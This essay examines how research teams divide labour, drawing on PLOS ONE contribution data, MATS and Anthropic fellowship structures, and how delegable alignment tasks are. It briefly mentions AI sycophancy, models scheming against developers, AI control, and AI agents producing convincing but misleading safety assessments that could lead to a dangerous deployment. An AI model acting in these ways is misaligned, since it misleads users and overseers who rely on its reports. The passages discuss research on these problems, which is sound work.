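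A team could also drop the statistician and let the student do both jobs. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 workers, where employees who used AI took on a broader range of tasks, often without being asked. A company isn't a research team, and informal extra work might never appear in a contribution statement. But the example shows that making skills easier to access can broaden jobs as well as narrow them.

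### Tasks that open and tasks that close

Language models don't help everyone equally. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, distinguish tasks that AI opens from tasks that it closes. AI opens a task when it lowers the technical skill required, so that more people can do it, as with data analysis in the social sciences. It closes a task when it mainly helps people who already have rare expertise, so that fewer people end up doing it. In theoretical physics, for example, a model can help explore candidate solutions, but using them still takes deep expertise.

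Whether a task opens or closes depends on who is able to do it, not on how many people the team assigns to it. In the cancer study, for example, the student could become able to fit the model even as the team goes from two analysts to one.

One activity can also contain both kinds of task. The student may now be able to produce an analysis but may still need the statistician to see that the odd batch violates one of its assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues would call this judgment, which they define to include sensitivity to context and the ability to come up with possible causes. They expect people to keep an advantage in judgment for perhaps ten years, but they assumed this in their model and did not test it.

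*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, a companion paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), finds that productivity depends heavily on thinly staffed tasks, because these become bottlenecks. If this is right, opening tasks to more team members may not relieve a lead much. Ten juniors who can all produce analyses, with one lead who can check them, would mostly create a longer queue of analyses for the lead to check.

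The Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft sold for its game console, is an older case of a cheap tool replacing specialists. A hack suddenly made motion sensing much cheaper for researchers. Teodoridis (2017), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the cheaper technology substituted for specialists in motion sensing and made it easier to involve specialists from other areas, through collaboration with people of broad knowledge. For instance, a team studying how stroke patients walk might once have needed an engineer who builds tracking systems. With a Kinect, someone who knows a little about both motion tracking and neurology could set up the measurements and work with a neurologist.

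The Kinect study is about the knowledge on a team, so it doesn't show whether members did fewer activities. One advantage it has over studies of ChatGPT is that a cheap motion sensor matters mostly to research that uses motion sensing, which leaves plenty of other research for comparison.

### *PLOS ONE* papers before and after ChatGPT

Bianchini and Coroama tested their predictions on 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025. They sorted the 14 CRediT roles into six groups of activities and used an event study, which compares outcomes in each year with those in a reference year. Their reference year is 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In simplified form, the regression is

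$$y_p = \alpha + \sum_{\tau \neq 2022} \beta_\tau\,\mathbf{1}(t_p = \tau) + \mathbf{x}_p'\boldsymbol{\theta} + \gamma_f + \varepsilon_p.$$

Here $y_p$ is an outcome for paper $p$, such as the share of its authors who helped write it, and $t_p$ is the year of publication. The controls $\mathbf{x}_p$ are team size, the number of countries, and the members' average publication record and career length, while $\gamma_f$ accounts for lasting differences between fields. The coefficient $\beta_{2025}$ is the difference in the outcome between 2025 and 2022 for papers alike in these respects. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the results for 2018–2021 and tested whether later years departed from it.

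The table shows the average share of a team's members who took part in each group of activities. The last column gives the adjusted change in percentage points.

| Activity group | CRediT roles | 2018–19 | 2024–25 | 2025 against 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Conceptualization, methodology | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 |
| Data and coding | Data curation, software | 39.9% | 42.6% | About 0 |
| Execution | Investigation, formal analysis, validation, visualization | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 |
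| Writing | Original draft, review and editing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 |
| Coordination | Supervision, project administration | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 |
| Funding and resources | Funding acquisition, resources | 30.9% | 29.3% | Roughly stable |

Participation in ideation and coordination was steady before 2022 and then fell. Participation in writing had been rising but began to fall, while participation in data and coding stopped rising. By 2025, the average author took part in about 0.08 fewer of the six groups than in 2022, and the Jaccard overlap between coauthors had fallen by 0.018.

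Lower participation and narrower individual roles always occur together, as in the cancer team's grid, though Bianchini and Coroama treat them as two findings. The four declines in the table add up to 7.6 percentage points, or 0.076 activities per author, which is nearly all of the 0.08 drop.

Overlap also tends to fall when everyone does less. A rough calculation suggests that the declines in the table would lower overlap by about 0.017 if people took on activities independently of one another. So there is evidence that slightly fewer people take part in each activity, but little evidence that activities have become easier to separate.

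### The change in people

For teams of six, a fall of 2.6 percentage points means that about one team in six would have one fewer member helping with ideation. Across all activities, a team of six would lose about half an entry from a grid with roughly 19 entries. In Haeussler and Sauermann's older data, going from three members to four lowered the share who wrote by about 8 percentage points, three times the fall in writing here.

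The fall since 2022 also mostly reverses an earlier rise. Authors took part in an average of 3.22 activity groups in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25. Teams shrank from 6.6 authors to 6.2 over the same period, and people in smaller teams normally do more. With team size and the other controls held constant, the difference between the two periods is about 0.04 activity groups per author.

The actual change in how people work could be larger, because a student who lets a model write most of the code still gets the software role, even if the work takes half as many hours as before.

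### New teams and established teams

Bianchini and Coroama expected language models to change established teams less, because their members would have to renegotiate who does what. They called a team established if exactly the same authors had published together before, and newly formed otherwise. In newly formed teams, participation between 2022 and 2025 fell by 3.0 points in writing, 2.7 in ideation, 1.6 in coordination and about 1 in execution. Each author took part in 0.087 fewer activity groups on average, which adds up to 0.6 fewer entries for a team of 6.9. Established teams didn't depart significantly from their earlier trend in any activity.

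There were 14,983 papers from established teams and 102,228 from new ones, so a small change among established teams would be harder to detect. But new teams also changed more in a direct comparison of the two groups, and the differences in ideation, execution, writing and coordination were significant when all years were included.

However, if the cancer team published a second paper without the pathologist, its five members would count as a newly formed team, even though they had all worked together. When the researchers split the newly formed teams by how many members had collaborated before, they found no consistent pattern. Participation in writing fell below its earlier trend even in teams where 50% to 75% of the members had earlier ties. If old habits held teams back, one would expect those teams to change less than teams of strangers.

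### A second study of mostly the same papers

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng and colleagues examined 137,120 papers and found that the number of roles per author fell from 4.78 to 4.56. The average overlap between coauthors' roles rose from 0.371 in 2020 to 0.379 in 2022, then dropped to 0.357 in 2025. The number of different roles on a paper fell only from 10.45 to 10.27, so most of the drop in roles per author came from fewer people sharing each role.

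They also tested whether certain roles still go together as they used to. Like Lu and colleagues, they compared real teams with shuffled ones. Their measure of how far the real role combinations differ from the shuffled ones (0 means no difference) went from −0.51 in 2018 to −0.39 in 2025. This is better evidence that activities are separable than the drop in overlap, because the shuffle holds constant how much each person does. But this change began before ChatGPT and sped up afterwards.

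Two roles became more common between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. The share of papers listing software rose from 40.6% to 43.4%, and the share listing validation rose from 54.1% to 55.2%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may be spending more effort checking model output. That would fit a team in which analyses have become easy to produce but are still hard to trust, though the 1.1-point increase in validation is small.

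The two studies agree, but they are far from independent. Of the 137,120 papers, 128,613 come from PLOS journals, and *PLOS ONE* is by far the largest of these, so most of the first study's papers are probably also in the second.

### Did language models cause it?

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so there is no comparison group of teams without access to it. An event study can only compare later years with earlier ones, and any difference could be due to something else that changed after 2022.

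The pandemic makes the earlier years a poor baseline. Two of the four years behind the trend line are 2020 and 2021, and many papers from 2022 report work done during the pandemic. If laboratory closures gave more people time to help with the writing, participation would have been unusually high in 2022 and would have fallen afterward even without language models.

Bianchini and Coroama also compared 2018–19 directly with 2024–25, which leaves out the pandemic years and the first year of ChatGPT. With the usual controls, participation in the later period was 2.2 points lower in ideation and execution, but 0.8 points higher in writing and 1.8 points higher in data and coding. So the decline in writing depends on using 2022 or the pandemic-era trend as the baseline.

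The pattern across activities doesn't fit the theory well either. Participation in ideation fell about as much as participation in writing, and coordination fell more than execution. The researchers had expected the largest effects in data analysis, coding and writing, and more moderate ones in ideation. The OpenAI usage figures they cite are consistent with this expectation. In June and July 2026, writing and communication made up more than 30% of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT, ideation 7% and research administration less than 2%.

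Differences between fields raise a similar doubt. The researchers tested eight outcomes in each of 21 fields. Medicine departed from its earlier trend in all eight and economics in six, but computer science did so only in ideation and coordination. Computer scientists presumably weren't slow to use language models, and the sample includes more computer science papers (3,398) than economics papers (2,471). Computer science is also the closest of these fields to alignment research. Some of the 33 departures across all fields will be due to chance, since 168 tests at the 5% level would produce at least eight on average even if nothing had changed.

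Authors may also have changed how they report their work, because public arguments about AI and authorship could have made them more careful about which roles they claim. Such a change and the end of the pandemic should both affect all teams, so the contrast between new and established teams counts against both explanations. The contrast isn't decisive, because an established team can copy the contribution statement from its last paper, which would make its division of labor look more stable than it is.

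Data on who used a model would help more than another comparison of years. Zheng and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of each paper's text resembles AI writing. Papers with more such text were more likely to list software and validation roles, even after accounting for field, year and number of authors. But teams that like new tools may write more software anyway. Bianchini and Coroama tried two methods of detecting AI writing and gave up on them, partly because they flagged papers from before language models existed. They instead propose rating AI involvement in each CRediT role from 0 to 5. These ratings would show which activities involved models, but not what the team would have done without them.

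On balance, the timing makes some effect of language models plausible, but the studies don't establish one.

### Coding agents and the size of teams

These papers also come too early to show much about coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists used such agents regularly. Use had surged only since late December 2025. Fourie followed 2,279 heads of research groups through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable link between a group's exposure to AI and the number of authors on its papers through 2025.

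For the longer run, Fourie offers a model in which a lead supplies judgment and team members carry out the work. AI makes execution cheaper, so the lead wants more of it, but AI also does a growing share of it. If it could eventually do every task, the number of members would be proportional to

$$m(s) = (1-s)\,\bigl[1-(1-r)s\bigr]^{-1/(1-\beta)},$$

where $s$ is the share of tasks that AI does, $r$ is its cost relative to a person's, and $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to more execution. With Fourie's benchmark values of $r=0.1$ and $\beta=0.6$, and the situation without AI set to 1:

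| Share of tasks done by AI | Total execution | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

As AI took over more of a team's tasks, a lead would hire more people until AI did about 93% of them, and then rapidly fewer. In Fourie's central forecast, this turning point comes in 2028 for work that AI can do entirely, such as some mathematics, assuming that researchers eventually adopt AI for all of it. If adoption stops somewhere between 80% and 100%, the chance of any turning point is only about one half.

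At 93% in the table, the lead would direct 93 times as much execution as before with the same amount of attention. In the model, output therefore grows more slowly than execution, to about 15 times its old level. The model leaves out the risk that the lead loses track and approves a wrong result. If checking each result takes a fixed amount of time, the team would stop growing much sooner.

The model also treats the lead's judgment as given. Fourie warns that if team members learn judgment by doing research, automating that work could leave fewer people able to lead later. Bianchini and Coroama have a similar worry about early-career researchers, but they didn't examine whether the people who dropped out of ideation were junior or senior. The difference matters because a student who no longer sits in on the planning loses a chance to learn how to choose a question, while a professor just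 saves time.

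## How alignment teams and training programs scope work for juniors

Besides research leads, alignment teams have three main roles. A research scientist designs, runs and interprets experiments. A research engineer builds the software the experiments need, such as code that trains a model or scores thousands of its answers. A research manager tracks progress, coordinates people and helps juniors who are stuck.

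Job titles often hide these differences. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its *Anthropic* page describes 11 mentors from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nine have the title "member of technical staff", but five of those nine lead a team or a research area.

Research and engineering jobs also overlap, especially at large companies. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security openings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. The organization tags each opening with the skills it needs most. Across all employers, 23% of the postings tagged for research were also tagged for software engineering. At six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the share was 46%. Many of the postings are for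 security or policy jobs, so these figures describe alignment teams only roughly.

The largest companies separate testing a safety idea from putting it into a product, according to the MATS report *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. An engineer who makes a deployed model refuse more harmful requests must avoid making it worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly give this product work to engineers who already know their systems, so an outsider is more likely to start in research.

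### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In May 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS published *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* ("yams" is an online name). They had conducted 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. All of the interviewees were anonymous. The report sorts researchers into three types:

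- *Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions.
- *Iterators* are strong empiricists who run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

These types describe what people are good at, so one job can suit more than one of them. Employers differed in which types they wanted:

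| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organizations had grown around one connector's idea, and their founders wanted people who would test that idea rather than bring their own. The large companies had a backlog of experiments to run, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Organizations began to need amplifiers as they approached 20 staff, which fits the idea that coordination takes more work as organizations grow.

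Iterators can also become useful sooner than connectors. According to yams and colleagues, a technically able person with a problem to work on and a supportive community can do useful research fairly quickly, while connectors develop mostly through long discussions with experts who have little time.

The report gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether 16 interviewees or 30 wanted iterators. It also measures what employers wanted to hire, and a founder with a research agenda has reason to prefer people who will carry it out, even if the field needs more people who can set agendas.

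### What employers have wanted since

MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. Employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. Interviewees said experienced engineers got more out of coding agents than juniors did, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. MATS hasn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

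The main complaint was a shortage of people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, and many promising juniors can't get in. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also describes a good supply of young researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could own and lead work independently. These three accounts probably draw on many of the same organizations, so they aren't independent confirmations.

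Job openings suggest the same pattern, though the sample is tiny. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 roles that eight organizations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excluded the large AI companies.

Some employers were more worried about other gaps. The 38 leaders in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the 2024 report, said about 18 months later on the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" for anyone trying to expand the field. Training more amplifiers could ease the shortage of supervision if these managers can take over enough of a lead's work.

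### Who did what on three alignment papers

Contribution statements show how some alignment projects divided their work. The three discussed here are all from 2026. This is a small sample, and teams that publish detailed statements may not be typical.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values last better when introduced early in a language model's training, by inserting first-person reflections on values into the training documents. Three co-leads ran most of the experiments and led the writing. Three senior researchers shaped the overall vision, and others helped with early evaluations or editing.

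*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Bozzon and colleagues, 2026) studies how people label data for AI alignment. Arzberger, the first author, took the lead in conceiving the study, designed it, collected the data and drafted the paper. Three colleagues gave input along the way, and a fourth helped analyze the data and revise the text.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has a larger team and a contributions statement with a separate heading for project management and mentorship. One author, LS, planned the paper, managed the project and was the main contact for three collaborators, giving input on their work throughout. Two more authors advised them. The team split the writing by topic. For instance, one collaborator drafted the section on clustering, another a comparison with a different method, and one of the advisers wrote most of the mathematical appendix.

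In the first two papers, the people who did most of the empirical work also led the writing. First authors in biomedicine also tend to do both, so this isn't evidence that alignment teams work differently. The mentorship heading is more unusual because it records who directed whom, which the *PLOS ONE* form didn't cover. It doesn't show how much direction each person needed.

### How a mentored project takes shape

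A MATS project begins with a mentor's research interests. MATS groups projects into streams, each under one or more mentors. In most of the streams below, the mentors also propose the projects. The table compares five streams that MATS advertised for 2026. Google DeepMind and Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, run two of them.

| Stream | Who proposes the project | Regular meetings | What fellows decide |
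|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mentors, sometimes fellows | Weekly | Which projects they prefer |
| Monitoring and stress-testing | Mentor, from a set list | Weekly | Most low-level details |
| Google DeepMind, on scheming and control | Mentor offers about five; fellows may suggest others | Weekly, 30 to 60 minutes | Nearly everything, with advice |
| Asymmetric Security | Mentors assign a direction | Weekly, one hour | Tactics |
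| Black-box monitoring | Mentor; everyone shares one project | Two one-hour group calls a week | Daily work and much of the direction |

Fellows in the Anthropic stream get about a week to try out projects before saying which they prefer, so a junior can discover that a dataset is unusable before committing months to it. Starting in the second week, each fellow joins a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Anthropic's own Fellows program works similarly. According to its latest announcement, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months.

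MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Longterm Wiki reports that the version MATS introduced in 2023 asked for a threat model (how an AI system could cause harm), a theory of change (how the project would help prevent it) and a plan with specific, measurable goals. So the junior, rather than the lead, writes much of the task's specification, and does so after starting the project.

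Another program, SPAR, is somewhat closer to handing juniors tasks, because mentors write a proposal for each project and are expected to keep a task management system showing what everyone has to do. But they also meet with the team every week and with each junior every week or two.

MATS promises at least one hour a week with a mentor. Over 12 weeks of 40 hours each, that is at least 12 hours of meetings for 480 hours of work. Mentors also spend time on messages, draft papers and extra calls. One stream focuses on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. According to MATS, the weekly hour in that stream includes going through the fellow's research log, and the mentor also encourages daily updates. A written log lets a lead see a bad choice after a few days rather than after the experiment is finished.

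Research managers also meet most fellows and mentors weekly to help with research strategy, coordination and obstacles, so a fellow may get about as much regular time with a manager as with a mentor. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor told MATS that research management had saved them four productive hours and increased what they accomplished by 10%. Four hours is a small saving for someone who spends at least an hour a week on each fellow, which suggests that managers add support more than they replace the mentor.

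Projects differ in who can change their course. In the Anthropic stream, the primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones. The Google DeepMind mentor tells fellows to treat suggestions as advice and expects them to own the project. The mentor for black-box monitoring hopes that after a few weeks fellows will understand the project better than the mentor does and have a clear idea of where it should go.

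Projects rarely come with a rule for when to stop. On MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, Sharkey compares interpretability to art, where projects are "never finished, only abandoned", and looks for fellows conscientious enough to get a project to a reasonably complete state. Conscientiousness would matter less if each project had a clear test of success. The program has one formal checkpoint, which decides who continues into a six-to-12-month extension after the main phase. According to MATS in January 2026, fellows need their mentor's endorsement to continue, and reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading also assess their milestones. Those who continue are expected to work much more independently.

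Juniors in these programs carry out research without constant direction, even though they rarely receive a specified task. They usually get a question, a starting method and weekly access to someone who can tell them when the question has changed. Mentors choose people who can work this way. Anthropic's mentors want someone who can run many experiments quickly, and Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly.

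### What the programs report about their fellows

MATS's published results look very good. By January 2026, the program had supported more than 500 researchers, who had coauthored over 160 papers. About 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, and around 10% had cofounded an organization or research team. Roughly 75% of fellows continued into the program's extension.

These numbers don't measure how much the program improved anyone. MATS had 461 applicants in the summer of 2023 and accepted 15% for its training phase, according to Longterm Wiki. The 2024 talent report says selection "does a lot of the heavy lifting", because accepting people who are already 90% of the way there is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. Many fellows might therefore have found a job in the field without the program. Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place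 would give a better idea of what the program adds.

After the 2023–24 winter program, mentors told MATS that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within the next year, and 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. These estimates are likely to be generous because the mentors had chosen the fellows and worked with them.

Anthropic's reported figures for fellows' outcomes have changed over time. In a job advertisement for cohorts starting in mid-2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The version of the advertisement in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* attributes the 80% to a single earlier cohort. By the latest announcement, the program had had more than 200 fellows, of whom over 65% had published work and over 35% had joined Anthropic.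 Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and fellows can decline job offers, so the lower percentages don't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse. The program also grew well beyond its pilot of 10 to 15 fellows and was shortened from six months to four.

A paper is also weak evidence that its junior author can work alone. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. Both may finish with a first-author paper, particularly if the mentor chose the question and noticed the problems. Independence matters more than the publication to a lead who wants to hand over work.

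### Lists of open problems

Some research leads publish lists of open problems to share their judgment about what to work on with people outside their teams. An early example is *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda published in late 2022 and early 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. Nanda grouped the problems by topic and rated their difficulty, so that a beginner could pick one without first learning which questions were open.

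The list is hard to judge as a way of handing over work because nobody seems to have published a full count of which problems people solved or how many people gave up. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, the list's author has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024. He now does less basic science and more work on practical uses, such as monitoring deployed AI systems. That doesn't make the earlier problems worthless, but someone who spent a year working alone on one could have solved it without learning that Nanda now considered other questions more important. A fellow would probably have heard about the change at the next weekly meeting.

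Nanda still suggests problems to applicants for his MATS stream, and he now also uses their attempts to decide whom to supervise.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is a more recent list, and the Fellows announcement refers readers to it for a fuller account of the research areas that interest the company. An area such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) is much broader than a task. A junior would still have to choose a question, a model to test and a result that would count against the idea. Anthropic's mentors help fellows make these choices.

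Funders told yams and colleagues that they would rather support independent researchers working on a few promising existing directions than on many speculative new ones. A list of research questions may therefore help someone without a supervisor find one that a funder will pay for, even if it gives little help once an experiment goes wrong.

Some mentors can't fully describe a project even a few months ahead. One MATS stream for autumn 2026 takes its direction from a published post about how future models might come to scheme against their developers. Its mentors warned applicants that it wasn't yet clear exactly what the project would look like by September.

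## Which alignment tasks can be specified well enough to hand over

Mentors in alignment programs rarely give juniors a fully specified task, but many of their projects contain parts that a lead could specify. Four tests help to find those parts:

- *Goal*: the lead can write down what the work should achieve.
- *Checking*: finding out whether the work succeeded costs less than doing it.
- *Context*: the work needs little knowledge that nobody has written down.
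- *Stability*: surprises seldom change the goal.

The checking test is easiest to express in hours. Suppose the lead would need $w$ hours to do a task herself, $s$ hours to specify it and $c$ hours to check each attempt, and each attempt passes with probability $p$. A junior then needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so handing over the task saves the lead time if

$$s + \frac{c}{p} < w.$$

With $w=20$, $s=3$, $c=1$ and $p=0.5$, she spends 5 hours instead of 20. If checking the work means redoing most of it, so that $c=15$, she spends 33 hours and should have done it herself. The formula assumes that her check is reliable. If wrong results pass, she still saves time but gets a wrong answer.

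### One project, seven activities

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a lead wants to know whether a model becomes less sycophantic when its training adds conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer after the user objects. The table rates each activity in this project. The ratings are the author's judgments, and nobody has measured them.

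| Activity | Goal | Checking | Context | Stability | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Lead, with the junior present |
| Defining the measure | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Lead and junior together |
| Building data | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Junior, after the lead checks a sample |
| Running | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Junior |
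| Analyzing | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Junior, for planned comparisons |
| Interpreting | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Lead and junior together |
| Writing | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good | Junior drafts, lead revises the claims |

**Choosing the question.** The lead can write "reduce sycophancy" in a sentence, but it is much harder to write down why sycophancy deserves three months of work or why she prefers one training change over ten others. She may not find out whether she chose well until long after the project ends.

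**Defining the measure.** A model can flatter people by agreeing with a false belief, praising a bad essay or taking their side in a quarrel. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define sycophancy as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. They measure it with several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. They found that optimizing a model for only one benchmark didn't produce an improvement that generalized, so a junior researcher who picked one convenient benchmark could get a misleading answer even after doing everything else correctly.

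The lead can write rules for building data and check a sample of the results. For example, the junior might take 500 factual questions that the model answers correctly and write two more versions of each, one where the user states a wrong belief and one where the user states the right one. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. They required correct labels, a clear difference from the other benchmarks, and responses that showed the behavior rather than confusion about the question. The untrained model also had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on at least 25 items. A junior could apply the numerical rules alone but might need help telling flattery from confusion.

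To run the experiment, the junior researcher trains the model with and without the change and scores both versions. Many mistakes are obvious because they crash the program, but some are not. For example, a wrongly formatted prompt can make the model worse at everything and still produce plausible scores. People who have made that mistake before know to look for it.

**Analyzing.** Suppose the results, which are invented, look like this:

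| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong, and the model gives in | 40% | 15% |
| User is right, and the model disagrees | 5% | 22% |

If the specification mentions only the first row, the junior will report a success, but the second row suggests the model has partly learned to contradict people. Either the lead has to think of that possibility before the junior builds the data, or the junior has to think of it and feel free to add a comparison.

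**Interpreting.** Whether the change helped depends on how often users are right, which the experiment doesn't measure. The change lowers the model's error rate from 22.5% to 18.5% if users are right half the time, but raises it from 8.5% to 21.3% if they are right nine times in ten. The original goal of making the model give in less often is therefore a poor one, and someone has to decide what should replace it.

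The junior can draft a paper's methods and results, and the lead can check them against the code and tables. The introduction is harder to delegate because it has to explain why the question was worth asking, and the lead may never have told the junior why.

Most of the empirical work could therefore go to a junior, while the lead chooses the question and interprets the results, much as large biomedical teams concentrate conceptual work. The ratings would differ for other projects. If the lead had invented a new kind of training, for instance, a junior might need long conversations with her even to run it.

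### The case for carving up the work

The optimistic argument is that a lot of alignment research has measurable targets and quick feedback. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- *Number-go-up* research succeeds if a clear quantitative measure improves.
- *Normal science* requires people to ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct.
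- *Conceptual research* can't rely mainly on experiments or formal proof, so people have to judge it by thinking about it.

Carlsmith distinguishes number-go-up work (improving a metric), normal science and conceptual work when he writes about delegating to AI systems, but the distinction also applies to people. He considers much of empirical alignment research to be normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. The sycophancy project contains all three kinds. Lowering the first row of the results table is number-go-up work, asking what the second row means is normal science, and deciding what an honest assistant owes a mistaken user is conceptual work.

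He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are strong. In the theoretical project about an agent that might let its operators switch it off, a lead could therefore hand over a lemma with a precise statement. A correct proof wouldn't show whether the assumptions describe any AI system that someone might build. So a junior can do some theoretical alignment research, but someone first has to turn the worry into a theorem.

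A lead can also judge the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. Carlsmith proposes studying how AI systems behave on tasks that are easy to check to predict how they will behave on tasks that are harder to check. Leads already do this when they trust a junior colleague's reading of a strange result because her last three readings held up. The inference is weaker if the earlier tasks called for different skills.

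Quick feedback reduces the time lost to a junior's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' setup, training takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so a bad idea wastes half an hour. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on something for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them. Those projects would pass the goal test but still take a lot of time and computing to check.

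### The case against

The opposing argument is that people who don't understand a problem can't commission a solution to it. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know what she needs or what is possible. A better expert wouldn't help much, and she couldn't recognize one anyway. Wentworth thinks anyone who hands alignment research to an AI would be in the same position.

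He gives an example of a failure that nobody notices. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Colleagues inspect the model's internal computations and find that it is only predicting the text that usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and so trusts its answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Since everyone thinks the check succeeded, they have no reason to try again, so trial and error can't correct the mistake.

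In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call tasks that are hard to supervise "fuzzy". They argue that on these tasks, even AI agents that aren't sabotaging the work could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment, which might lead developers to deploy a dangerous system by accident.

This matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 data analyses contain a serious error and the lead catches 15 of them. She accepts 85 analyses, of which about 6% are wrong. Now suppose 60 of 100 conceptual arguments are wrong and she catches 20. She accepts 80, and half of them are wrong. If she handed over more arguments at these rates, she would accept more wrong conclusions without knowing which ones they were.

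Several people objected in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Jonathan Paulson argued that its reasoning would rule out most white-collar work, since people often hire others to do thinking they couldn't do themselves. Tim Cook, then head of Apple, couldn't have designed an iPhone alone. Paulson argued that such delegation works because checking is often easier than doing. Wentworth answered that it usually works for other reasons. The buyer could have done each piece, wants a standardized product whose quality other experts maintain, or only needs to look busy to outsiders.

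He also described his uncle, who hired someone to build an app for his septic business. The uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't pick out a competent programmer or afford to keep paying for failed apps. In the formula above, $c$ was small, but $p$ was small too and each attempt was expensive.

A commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed that a non-expert can commission a project if it is verifiable, achievable and suited to a bounty, meaning that the buyer can describe the result and credibly promise a reward for it. President Kennedy didn't have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that nobody has such a test for whether an AI system is aligned. Steven Byrnes pointed out that if people can't recognize a good solution, doing the research themselves won't help either. Wentworth replied that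 people who hope to outsource the problem have usually not tried hard to understand it. He advises gaining expertise first, and expects even partial understanding to help.

When a lead hands work to juniors, the size of the task matters most. A lead who asks for a comparison of two trained models is nothing like the client in the sketch, because she could do the comparison herself and would recognize most mistakes. She is probably like the client if she asks a junior to "find out whether this model is safe". Wentworth's argument is persuasive about that broader request but much less so about the comparison.

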